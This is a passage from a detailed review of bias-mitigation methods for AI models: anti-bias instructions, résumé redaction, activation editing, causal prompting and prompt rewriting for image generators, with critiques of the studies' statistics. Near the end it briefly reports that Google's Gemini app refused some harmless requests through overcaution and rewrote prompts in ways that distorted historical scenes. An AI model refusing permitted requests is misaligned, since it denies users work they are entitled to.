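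Gerszberg and colleagues published their hiring-manager study in April 2026 but tested much older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They tried asking for reasons and adding a sentence about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion, but neither reliably reduced gender bias. With GPT-3.5, the differences in hiring between candidates with different pronouns were statistically significant when the prompt included the diversity sentence (p < 10⁻⁸⁶), but not when it was left out (p = 0.26).

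Asking for reasons also reduced the number of people the models hired, by 15% in the tests that used male and female names and by 26% in those that used pronouns. When the prompt already contained the diversity sentence, asking for reasons reduced hiring by 40% and 34%, respectively. After a 40% reduction, a model that had accepted 50 of 100 candidates would accept 30. Measuring only the gap between men and women would miss this drop, which affects every applicant.

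Newer models don't benefit consistently either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models compare job candidates, with and without giving a short explanation for their choices. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 points without explanations to 7.2 with them, though it shrank in some models and grew in others.

Giving the model a fair-minded role has similarly uneven results. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries from résumés while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert who had fairness training and used standardized methods. All five still estimated higher salaries for the male versions of the résumés when playing the expert. Compared with the recruiter role, the gap was larger in some models and smaller in others.

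### The case for instructions

An instruction is easy to add, and it works with commercial models whose weights customers can't see. Unlike redaction, it leaves in the information that the model needs, and it can at least describe which uses of that information are acceptable. A chatbot that gives medical advice may need a patient's age and sex, although neither should affect how thoroughly it answers. A recruiter might want the model to read a candidate's full work history without counting a career break for childcare against her.

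The evidence that instructions fail is also limited. Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's tests contained an anti-bias instruction, so their results show how much bias remained but not how much the instructions removed. The gaps might have been larger without them. A company that can't redact the attribute can reasonably start by adding an instruction, provided it then measures the effect in its own prompts, including any change in the overall acceptance rate.

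### What redaction leaves behind

Redaction removes only the signals that somebody has thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks took the names off the résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Despite the anti-bias instructions, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B both favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The colleges differ in more than race, but Karvonen and Marks argue that the models were responding at least partly to race, because suppressing the models' internal signal for race greatly reduced the gap.

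Tan and colleagues tested less obvious proxies. They wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups, such as Malay women or Chinese men. The models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and gender from hobbies and activities. Résumés with markers of Chinese and White men tended to do best, and those with markers of Indian and Malay candidates did worst.

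An employer could delete the languages too. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether that would be enough by giving all 620 résumés the same language entry and varying only the text about community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the candidate's background 75.7% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, and their success rate ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were subtle.

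But a model that can infer an attribute does not necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao asked for suitability scores, the scores of minority candidates and otherwise identical Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. In causal terms, the text carried information about the attribute, but that information had almost no effect on the score.

The two studies used different models, job markets and language entries, any of which could explain why one found clear disparities and the other did not. The measure may also matter. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group's résumés tied for the top score for a job, so a single point could put a candidate on or off the shortlist even if average scores were nearly the same. Forced choices can exaggerate differences even more. When Chen and Xiao's models had to choose between two candidates, they selected minority candidates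 at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie.

Redacting more of a résumé can also remove information relevant to the job, such as colleges, languages and volunteering. A program that deleted everything correlated with race or sex would leave little of the résumé.

### Editing the signal inside the model

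Karvonen and Marks instead give the model the whole résumé and suppress what it infers about race and gender. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. One direction, for example, runs from "more male" to "more female". Activation editing shifts activations along such a direction while the model runs.

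The method has four steps, which the researchers carry out separately for race and gender at every layer:

1. Run the model on simple prompts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₀.
2. Subtract r₀ from r₁, divide each number in the result by its usual spread (the standard deviation), and rescale the list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
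3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₀·u), where the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the female average lies at 3 along the gender direction and the male average at 1. The midpoint is 2, so activations at 2.7 and 1.2 both move to 2. Their components at right angles to the direction stay the same. Moving activations to zero along the direction would be simpler, but zero may be far from any value that normally occurs, and doing so left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

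This edit adds a step to the calculation f in the equation output = f(prompt, noise; weights). It leaves the prompt and the stored weights unchanged, so it is neither a prompt change nor retraining, and switching it off immediately restores the original model. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2026) proposes another method of this kind, which temporarily dampens selected neurons as a conversation develops. Such methods require access to the model's internal signals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

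The table gives the racial gap in interview rates for the four open-weight models, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers mean Black candidates had the higher interview rate. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Simple prompts | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and editing | Change in MMLU |
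|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.48 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from short, artificial scenarios with explicit signals of race and gender, yet the edit also worked on real résumés and on the résumés with colleges instead of names. This transfer is the strongest evidence for the method, because a company can't list every proxy in advance.

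The 2.5-point limit applies to averages over the four instructions, however, and an employer would use only one. With the advice to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points after editing, up from 3.6 before. With the emphatic warning, it favored the historically Black colleges by 8.6 points before editing and the mostly White ones by 4.5 after. Each figure is based on 222 decisions per group, so some of the variation is probably chance.

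Editing also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates. After editing, it accepted 67% of both, more than it had previously accepted from either group. Mistral's rate moved the other way, to about 33% for both groups, close to its original rate for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a gap does not by itself explain why both groups' rates would rise or fall. An employer would have to adjust its threshold after installing the edit. It could compare the new rate with the rate on redacted résumés, much as Christian and Mazor did, to check whether the model would have produced the same rate without information about race.

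Changing a model's behavior also doesn't guarantee that the signal is gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a simpler technique, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations of Llama-2-7B to switch the gender it refers to. The model then preferred words for the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but a freshly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the activations 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the change. A stronger method lowered this to 63.3%, but it also made a classifier 6.7 points less accurate at recovering the person's profession. Karvonen and Marks's edit instead moves the signal to a midpoint, and they judged it by the model's resulting decisions. It may still leave traces of race or gender that would affect decisions in prompts they did not try.

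## Prompting methods derived from a causal diagram

An instruction to ignore gender doesn't specify how to do so. A developer can be more specific by drawing a causal diagram, finding the paths along which gender affects the answer, and writing a prompt to block each one. This takes more effort and usually more calls to the model, so it is worthwhile only if the prompts work better than a well-worded instruction.

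### Blocking the paths from gender to an answer

A model is asked who "she" is in a sentence about a driver who offered a teacher a ride "but she had an accident". The driver is the more likely answer, but the model may choose the teacher because it associates teaching with women. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) diagrams how this could happen inside the model. In the diagram, the model's representation of facts that don't mention gender, such as who is likely to have an accident, and its representation of text that does, such as the word "she", both directly affect its choice. Gender can also affect the choice through the facts, because the model's representations of a driver and a teacher may already include a gender.

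The researchers trace such associations to selection, which means that some combinations of gender and occupation appear in the training data more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all drivers are women, but the data include 90% of the texts about male drivers and only 30% of those about female drivers. Three-quarters of the drivers in the data are then men, although neither gender nor occupation affects the other. Li and colleagues treat a prompt as a further selection that can offset the original one. They don't call it an intervention on the model's representations, because a prompt can't set those to chosen values.

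Their diagram leads to three kinds of prompt.

| Aim | Example |
|---|---|
| Rely on gender-free facts | Tell the model that "the driver had an accident" is more likely than "the teacher had an accident", then ask who "she" is |
| Separate gender from occupation | "Assume male and female are equally represented in drivers and in teachers" |
| Ignore text about gender | "Do not answer the question using gender information" |

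Li and colleagues argue that the decision is independent of gender if all three prompts achieve their aims. Their proof shows that each of the decision's two causes is independent of gender, but the conclusion requires the two causes to be jointly independent of it. Suppose the facts point to the driver in half of the sentences and to the teacher in the rest, and the model's representation of the text records only whether the pronoun fits the stereotype for that occupation. Neither piece of information reveals the pronoun on its own, but "driver" and "fits" together mean "he", so the model could still answer "driver" for every "he" and "teacher" for every "she". Li and colleagues also accept that real prompts may fall short of their aims, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

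They used WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences in which a pronoun either fits or contradicts a stereotype about an occupation. Their main method, Dual Directional Prompting, replaces the pronoun with each occupation in turn and asks the model which sentence is more likely in real life. It then repeats the model's answer back to it, adds that people in both occupations are equally likely to be male or female, and asks the original question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on sentences that require world knowledge, first for pronouns that fit the stereotype and then for those that contradict it.

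| Model | Original question only | Full method | Gender-free question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0 / 63.0 | 84.7 / 72.7 | 80.7 / 80.7 |
| Claude 2 | 92.1 / 67.6 | 75.2 / 74.1 | 76.0 / 76.0 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0 / 82.5 | 96.7 / 94.6 | 96.3 / 96.2 |

The full method greatly narrowed the gap in all three models. With Claude 2, though, most of the narrowing came from a 17-point drop in accuracy on the stereotypical sentences, while accuracy on the others rose by 6.5 points.

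The last column, which adds up figures from the researchers' error analysis, suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop after the gender-free question. In every model, the answers to that question were more accurate on average than the full method's answers, and they had almost no gap. Asking the original question afterwards mostly brought the bias back. Stopping early works because gender never determines the right answer in WinoBias. In a sentence about a mother and her son, deleting "she" would remove the information that identifies the person.

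Li and colleagues also tried the prompts in different combinations. The table gives the gap in percentage points where they reported one.

| Prompts used | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| Ignore gender | 27.8 | |
| Equal representation | | 18.3 |
| Gender-free facts | | 4.8 |
| Ignore gender + equal representation | 4.2 | |
| Gender-free facts + equal representation | 1.1 | 2.2 |
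| All three | 1.0 | |

(The GPT-4 baseline is higher here than the 15.5 points in the main results.)

The instruction to ignore gender didn't reduce bias in Claude 2 when used alone, which fits the idea that blocking one path leaves others open. The effect of the sentence about equal representation is harder to assess because the researchers reported different combinations for the two models. Adding it to that instruction made a large difference in Claude 2, but using it alone made almost none in GPT-4. Either the model or the combination could explain why the results differ.

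The researchers tested the method on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. They replaced the people in each question with "Person X" and "Person Y" and had GPT-4 Turbo answer that version. They then gave the model that answer and told it not to use the social category. When the text contained enough information to answer, accuracy on questions about socio-economic status rose from 68.4% to 97.6%.

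### Replacing the attribute at random

Another approach is to rewrite the input with a randomly chosen gender, ask the question, and repeat. This is meant to keep the person's original gender from affecting the result. Cotta and Maddison (2024) explain in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* why this can work for a population but fail for an individual.

Suppose Ann and Beth each write "worked in a team" on their résumés, and a model accepts only résumés that include "led a team". If they had been men, Ann would have written "led a team", perhaps because someone would have promoted her, but Beth would still have written "worked in a team". Because both résumés use the same phrase, a program that rewrites them as a man's can't tell Ann from Beth. It has to guess, and it writes "led a team" half the time.

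| | Chance of acceptance as a woman | Chance of acceptance as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 25% | 50% |
| Beth | 25% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

The 25% comes from the program choosing "man" half the time and then "led a team" half of those times. If Ann had been a man, her résumé would already have said "led a team" and kept that phrase whenever the program chose "man". The average is the same for men and women, but Ann's own chance depends on her gender. More rewrites would only make the estimates of the two percentages more precise.

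The remedy is to give the program more information about the person, S. Cotta and Maddison call a prediction Y stratified invariant if, for all values a and a′ of the attribute and every value s,

P(Y(a) = y | S = s) = P(Y(a′) = y | S = s)

If S is the same for everyone, this only requires equal results across the population. If S contains every background variable that affects the prediction, the requirement amounts to counterfactual fairness as defined by Kusner and colleagues. In the example, S could record whether the person would have led a team as a man. Ann's chance would then be 50% and Beth's zero, whatever their gender.

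The diagram helps the developer choose S. In one of the researchers' tasks, a model predicts from a biography whether the person is a nurse or a surgeon. They assume that occupation affects the biography's content and is correlated with gender, so they set S to the occupation and compare male nurses with female nurses and male surgeons with female surgeons. If S accounts for all the confounding, a tester can check stratified invariance with ordinary data by seeing whether predictions depend on gender among people with the same S. This condition is a causal assumption that the tester can't confirm from the data.

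Their method, out-of-context prompting, has the model do the rewriting:

1. If S is unknown, ask the model to guess it from the text.
2. Tell the model that it is an expert in hiding information and ask it to "rewrite the following text such that the reader cannot infer" the person's gender. Supply S as secret information that must remain true of the text.
3. Choose a gender at random and ask the model, now in the role of a writing assistant, to add it.
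4. Ask the original question about the new text.
5. Repeat the process, usually three times, and take the majority answer.

Hiding one gender and adding another are separate steps because a model that tries to do both at once may overlook subtle references.

Guessing S, here the person's occupation, can bring the bias back. If the model guesses "nurse" because the biography is about a woman, the rewritten text may preserve that guess. Cotta and Maddison acknowledge that the guarantee then applies to people with the same guessed occupation rather than the same real occupation. When they measured bias using the real occupations, it still fell in all three models they tested.

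The method reduced bias, measured as the largest difference between groups with the same S, in 23 of 27 combinations of models and tasks. An instruction to imagine a redacted version of the person's profile reduced it in only 9 of the 24 combinations where it was tested. With GPT-3.5, the difference in how often the model called comments about Muslims and comments about Christians toxic fell from 34 points to 6. For biographies, the gender difference fell from 16 points to 10. This is much weaker evidence because, with about 50 texts in each group, an unbiased model that gave each answer half the time would score about 11 points by chance.

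The researchers also tested whether a more detailed S brings the method closer to treating individuals alike. They used language models' tendency to suggest eucalyptus as the favorite food of a man who likes koalas. They wrote texts that combined such an irrelevant preference with three background facts, and included one, two or all three facts in S. GPT-4o-mini's answers generally depended less on the preference as S included more facts, as the theory predicts. The improvement wasn't steady in one of the three tasks, and the method never removed the dependence completely. Each task had only eight combinations of background facts, so a single combination could change the result by 12.5 points.

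### Using the model's reasoning as a mediator

The front-door criterion is a way to calculate the effect of X on Y when an unmeasured confounder affects both. It requires a mediator M that meets three conditions:

- Every causal path from X to Y passes through M.
- Nothing confounds X and M.
- Holding X fixed removes all confounding between M and Y.

The effect then follows from the front-door formula:

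P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

In the standard example, an unmeasured gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, a researcher can measure how smoking affects tar, then how tar affects cancer among people with the same smoking habits, and combine the two to estimate how smoking affects cancer.

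Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, apply the formula to stereotypes. X is the question, Y is the answer, and M is the reasoning that the model writes before answering. The confounder is the social bias that the model absorbed from its training data. In one of their examples, a retiree and a high schooler discuss risky behavior such as starting fights, and the question is "Who is a risk-taker?" The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "Can't answer". The method works as follows:

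1. Have the model reason through the question ten times. Six of the ten answers are "the high schooler".
2. Group similar chains of reasoning and choose one to represent each group. The groups' shares, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, estimate P(m | x).
3. For each representative, find worked examples with similar but biased reasoning. Put these examples and their corrected versions into the prompt, and ask the question five more times.
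4. Average the new answers, weighted by the groups' shares.

"Can't answer" is now the response 100%, 60% and 100% of the time in the three groups. The weighted average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so the method gives the correct answer.

The front-door weights did not contribute to this success, because "Can't answer" has a majority in every group and would win with any weights. The worked examples changed the answer, but they only loosely approximate the formula's average over other questions, x′. Yang and colleagues select examples that resemble the model's reasoning and keep the original question in the prompt. Applying the formula literally would mean combining reasoning about the retiree with unrelated questions, where it would make no sense.

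The front-door formula also corrects for confounding, which is absent here. As with the brand logos in generated images, training data affect the model but not a question that a tester has chosen. P(y | do(x)) therefore equals P(y | x), the model's ordinary distribution of answers, and a correct front-door calculation would reproduce the 60% vote for the high schooler. The stereotype is part of the question's effect on the answer, so calculating that effect accurately doesn't remove it.

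The method can still be useful. On BBQ's questions about age, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 65.5% to 99.0%, while accuracy with two instructions to avoid bias was 64.0% and 60.0%. But it lowered Qwen-3-32B's accuracy on questions about sexual orientation from 91.9% to 88.8%. The instructions also came without worked examples, which can help a great deal by themselves. In Li and colleagues' tests, eight worked examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on BBQ's socio-economic questions from 68.4% to 87.2%.

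Yang and colleagues' ablations don't isolate the causal part either. They used the StereoSet benchmark, where their score combines lack of stereotyping with sensible language. On its two sets of questions, the full method scored 86 and 92 out of 100. Without the grouping step, it scored 82 and 84. Choosing the worked examples at random gave 80 and 86. Reversing the order of the examples gave 78 and 86, though the front-door formula has no term for their order. A more relevant test would keep the examples and weight every group of reasoning equally.

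### Whether the reasoning carries the whole effect

Yang and colleagues assume that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already used the same formula in *Causal Prompting*, although they cited evidence that a model's answer doesn't necessarily follow from its reasoning. They also acknowledged leaving out confounding between the reasoning and other variables so that their diagram would fit the criterion. Such confounding appears in one of Yang and colleagues' own examples, where a model is asked which of two receptionists stole something and reasons from a racist stereotype that the Black receptionist did it. The third condition fails because the bias has affected the reasoning.

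Experiments with hints cast doubt on the first condition. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds hints to questions and divides each hint's effect into an indirect part, which passes through the written reasoning, and a direct part, which bypasses it. The front-door criterion requires the direct part to be zero. The direct part was usually larger for hints in metadata, while the indirect part was usually larger for hints that used black squares. With Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning counteracted the metadata hints. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) likewise reports that the same internal features had similar effects whether a model reasoned first or answered directly.

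Before relying on the front-door formula, a developer can measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) proposes an index from 0 to 1, based on how much more the answer is affected by disrupting the model's internal states at the reasoning text than by a control disruption. A low value means that the answer depends little on the written reasoning. For a sensitive attribute, a more direct test is to change the attribute in the question while keeping the reasoning text the same. If the answer changes, the reasoning text doesn't carry the attribute's whole effect.

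### Contrasting several contexts

Some methods need more than access to the prompt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-CCD*, adjust the scores, called logits, that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. In one task, a model predicts from census records whether people have high incomes. Besides running it on the record alone, the researchers run it with three different introductions. One associates women with high incomes ("Women are frequently recognized in high-income professions"), another does the same for men, and the third is neutral. They combine the logits as follows:

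adjusted = neutral + α × (women − men) + β × (neutral − no introduction)

The weights α and β add up to 1 and depend on how the introductions shift the model's attention between words about gender and the rest of the record.

As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of a high-income prediction for a woman are −0.5 with no introduction, −0.4 with the neutral one, 0.2 with the one about women and −0.6 with the one about men. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.3, the adjusted value is −0.4 + 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.19, which raises the probability from 38% to 55%. Liu and colleagues say that the β term keeps the result close to the model's original prediction, but as written it moves the result further away. Here, it adds 0.03 to a value that is already above the original −0.5.

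With Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced the gap between men and women in high-income predictions from 12.6 points to 1.8, and raised accuracy from 76.0% to 81.3%. When the same model predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the racial gap fell only from 36.9 points to 25.3. These are observed gaps rather than causal effects, so an analyst who accepts differences due to occupation or working hours would need another measure to tell whether the method had corrected too much. The method needs access to a model's logits and attention, so Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

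### Separating the diagram from the extra steps

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that a method based on a diagram can improve on a well-worded instruction. They had models make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, using four instructions that had reduced discrimination in earlier work. They then added a step in which the model first decided without demographic information, and was given that decision along with the full case. This step further narrowed the gaps between age, gender and ethnic groups in all four models, but never eliminated them.

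But the added step is redaction, which a developer could think of without a diagram. Cotta and Maddison's method also begins by hiding the attribute, and they compare it with instructions and step-by-step reasoning, not with the hiding step alone. Adding a random gender afterwards may help, because the model then receives ordinary-looking text. GPT-4o refused many of Hoffstedde and colleagues' redacted résumés, apparently because of the placeholder. Running the method with and without the random gender would show whether adding it helps.

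The methods also use more computation. Out-of-context prompting takes about ten model calls per question when it includes three rewrites and a guess at S, and the front-door example took 25. A fair comparison would run a plain instruction the same number of times and take the majority answer.

Researchers could test whether the diagram matters by repeating the procedure with a deliberately wrong one. In the biography task, they could tell the rewriting model to preserve the person's hometown instead of their occupation. If bias fell as much and accuracy held up, the benefit would come from the rewriting, and the developer would not need the diagram.

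## Rewriting prompts for image generators

When someone asks an image generator for a laptop and gets one with an Apple logo, the prompt contains no brand name to remove. To change the result through the prompt, a developer has to add something, such as a description of a different kind of laptop. The same is true when requests for a doctor keep producing images of white men. An addition that suits one request can spoil another.

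### Replacing a brand's look

CIDER, the method that Shen and colleagues developed for brand bias, chooses its additions after examining a first attempt:

1. Generate an image from the user's prompt.
2. Search the image for brands. One program looks for logos, and another compares the image with a database of brand styles, such as Disney's architecture.
3. If either program finds a brand, check a cache for an earlier correction of the same brands.
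4. If the cache has none, give the image and the list of brands to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can read both images and text. Gemini breaks each brand's look down into features and proposes alternatives to each feature.
5. Score the alternatives, add the best ones to the prompt and store them in the cache.
6. Generate a new image from the longer prompt.

The score of an alternative a is

score(a) = w × [1 − cos(a, f)] + (1 − w) × cos(a, s)

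where f is the brand feature to replace and s is the main subject of the prompt. The term cos measures how similar two phrases are in meaning, according to a model called CLIP. The first part of the score rewards distance from the brand, the second rewards relevance to the subject, and w sets the balance between them.

Suppose the feature is "smooth silver metal" and the subject is a laptop. The scores below, for three values of w, are based on invented similarities.

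| Alternative | Similarity to feature | Similarity to subject | w = 0.1 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished steel case | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Carved walnut case | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coral reef texture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

A low w leads to the steel case, which still looks like an Apple product, and a high w leads to the coral reef. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied w with the image model Seedream 3.0. Low values tended to replace one brand with another, while high values produced incoherent ideas, and the image model then produced images based on its usual associations. They chose a w of 0.4.

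CIDER's cache reduces the number of calls to Gemini. Across 20 random orderings of the prompts, the number of calls leveled off after an initial phase. But the cache looks up corrections by brand, while the score also depended on the subject of the prompt that first triggered the correction. CIDER could therefore reuse the walnut case, chosen for a laptop, when Apple's style appears on a wristwatch. Users might also tire of getting the same walnut design each time they ask for a laptop.

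### What the brand scores show

Shen and colleagues wrote 220 test prompts, 100 of them likely to evoke one brand and 120 likely to evoke several, such as a request for basketball sneakers next to a sports drink. To score an image, Gemini lists the brands it finds and its confidence in each, from 0 to 1. With the confidences in descending order, the Brand Neutrality Score is

score = exp(−0.75Φ), where Φ = s₁ + 0.9s₂ + 0.81s₃ + …

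An image with no brands scores 100%. An image with one brand detected with full confidence scores exp(−0.75), or 47.2%, and an image with two such brands scores exp(−0.75 × 1.9), or 24.1%.

The table shows average scores for four image models. For the second column, the researchers added words such as "no logo" to the prompt, a method they call negative prompting. For the third, Gemini rewrote the prompt without ranking alternatives.

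| Model | Original prompt | Negative prompting | Direct rewrite | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 29.70 | 38.75 | 41.65 | 43.89 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32.38 | 38.84 | 37.97 | 51.78 |
| FLUX.1 | 31.83 | 33.73 | 35.75 | 46.48 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 29.94 | 38.84 | 34.71 | 48.91 |
| Average | 31.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 47.8 |

CIDER did best with every model, but its average score of about 48% is close to that of an image with one brand detected with certainty, so it reduced brands without eliminating them. The average doesn't show how many images had no brands, since it would be about the same if 31% had none and the rest had two each. The share of images with no brand would be more useful to a company worried about trademarks.

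False detections of brands probably lower the scores a little. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* tested ten image-reading models, not including Gemini, on 1,200 generated images without brands. Depending on the model, they reported a brand in about 20% to 59% of the images. If Gemini wrongly reported one brand, with full confidence, in 20% of images without brands, a set containing no brands would score 89%. Even at an error rate of 59%, the set would score 69%, so such errors can't explain most of the gap between CIDER's score and 100%.

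The ranking step matters more than having a powerful model rewrite the prompt. Without ranking, Gemini's rewrites did no better on average than adding "no logo". Part of CIDER's gain over the original prompts may come from trying again. If a prompt produces a logo 60% of the time, regenerating the images with logos once would reduce the rate to 36% with no change to the prompt. The direct-rewrite version also gets a second attempt, so this can't explain CIDER's lead over it.

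CIDER lowered image quality only slightly, scoring less than 3% below the original prompts on automatic measures of visual appeal, fit with the prompt and general human preference. Shen and colleagues say this resolves the trade-off between removing brands and preserving quality. But CIDER scored lower than negative prompting on fit with the prompt in three of the four models, as one would expect from a method that adds things to the prompt that the user didn't mention.

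A bigger problem is that Gemini both proposes the changes and scores the results. If it doesn't recognize a furniture maker's style, it won't replace that style or count it afterwards. It could also replace a famous brand with a lesser-known one and give the image a perfect score. The researchers report that graduate students also preferred CIDER's images in a blind comparison. The improvement is therefore unlikely to exist only in Gemini's scores, but using a second model as judge would give a better estimate of its size.

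CIDER also corrects only the brands that its detectors find, so any brand they miss reaches the user unchanged. *UNBRANDING* trained a different set of object detectors on 4,800 images labeled for distinctive shapes as well as logos. Those detectors agreed with human labels only 54% of the time, compared with 91% for the best vision-language model.

The logo may not be the most recognizable part of a brand. When the same researchers removed the BMW badges from 99 pictures of cars, a vision-language model still identified every car as a BMW, presumably from features such as the grille. An image generator could therefore leave out the logo as instructed and still produce an obvious BMW. In their benchmark, telling FLUX.1-dev to leave out the brand reduced the share of images with the brand only from 74.7% to 73.2%. Some of those prompts named the brand, which makes the test harder than Shen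 and colleagues' generic requests.

Shen and colleagues compared CIDER only with other prompts, not with a retrained model, so their results can't show whether rewriting prompts or retraining removes more brands. *UNBRANDING* compared a prompt instruction with models whose weights researchers had edited, but did not include CIDER.

### Whether CIDER corrects for confounding

Shen and colleagues describe CIDER as a front-door adjustment, the technique that Zhang and colleagues applied to written reasoning in *Causal Prompting*. Let P be the prompt, I the first image, M the additions and I′ the final image. Their equation is

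P(I′ | do(P)) = Σ P(I′ | M, P) × P(M | I, P) × P(I | P)

with the sum over all possible first images and additions. The right-hand side multiplies the probabilities of CIDER's three steps and adds up the ways of reaching the final image. By the ordinary rules of probability, the result is P(I′ | P), the distribution of final images for that prompt. Nothing in the calculation corrects for a confounder.

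The front-door formula also averages over the other prompts that could have occurred, and this average removes the confounding. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) applies the formula to the reverse task, describing images in words, and includes the corresponding average over other images. CIDER could hardly do the same, because it would have to combine the walnut case with prompts about castles and fast-food restaurants.

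CIDER doesn't meet the conditions for the formula either. The formula requires every causal path from the prompt to the final image to pass through the additions, but CIDER appends the additions to the original prompt, so the original words still affect the image directly. The formula also requires that nothing confound the prompt and the additions. In Shen and colleagues' diagram, the training data affects both the prompt and the image, and because Gemini chooses the additions after seeing the first image, the training data would affect the additions too.

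Even a correct front-door adjustment would not remove the logos. As with the questions about stereotypes, there is no confounding, so P(image | do(prompt)) equals P(image | prompt). If 60 of 100 requests for a laptop produce an Apple logo, the estimated probability of a logo under do(prompt) is also 60%.

CIDER works, to the extent that it does, by replacing the prompt with a better one. It is an input intervention in which the rewriting function g also sees a first attempt:

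output = f(g(prompt, first image), noise; weights)

The researchers measured the reduction in brands by running the same models with and without CIDER, so the effect is causal whether or not their diagram is correct. Mislabeling the method as a front-door adjustment matters mainly for what a developer can expect on new prompts. A valid front-door adjustment removes confounding whenever its assumptions hold, but CIDER works only if its detectors find the brand and Gemini suggests a usable alternative. Developers need to test both steps on each new kind of request.

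### Adding people's attributes

Companies were rewriting prompts to change who appears in images well before CIDER. OpenAI did so with DALL·E 2 in 2022. With DALL·E 3 the following year, ChatGPT wrote the prompts that went to the image model. In early trials, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to vary its descriptions of people when the user hadn't described them. ChatGPT also described branded objects in generic terms.

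OpenAI acknowledged that such rewriting could change the meaning of a prompt. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. On OpenAI's internal measure of good rewriting, tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step with another model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI initially released the version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs between performance, speed and user experience.

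Google's Gemini app became the best-known case of overcorrection. In February 2024, about three weeks after adding image generation to the app, Google stopped it from making pictures of people. The app had produced racially diverse Nazis, among other historical errors. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

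Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, mentioned only "tuning". According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, the app had been rewriting users' prompts to make the images more diverse. If so, at least part of the problem came from the app's prompt rewriting rather than the weights of its image model, Imagen 2.

This kind of rewriting can reduce skew or create it, depending on the target share. For "someone walking a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, a mix of ethnicities is a reasonable target. For German soldiers in 1943, the target is close to the historical make-up of the army. Adding random ethnicities therefore reduces skew for the first prompt and creates it for the second. A rewriter has to detect when the context determines an attribute that the user hasn't stated, and its developer has to test it on prompts that it should leave unchanged.

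Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again in August 2024, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical changes and better sets of test prompts but gives no details.

### How one correction shifts another attribute

Even a well-chosen addition to a prompt can affect more than the attribute it names. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. The violinist tended to look Asian when the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, but not when it described him as African.

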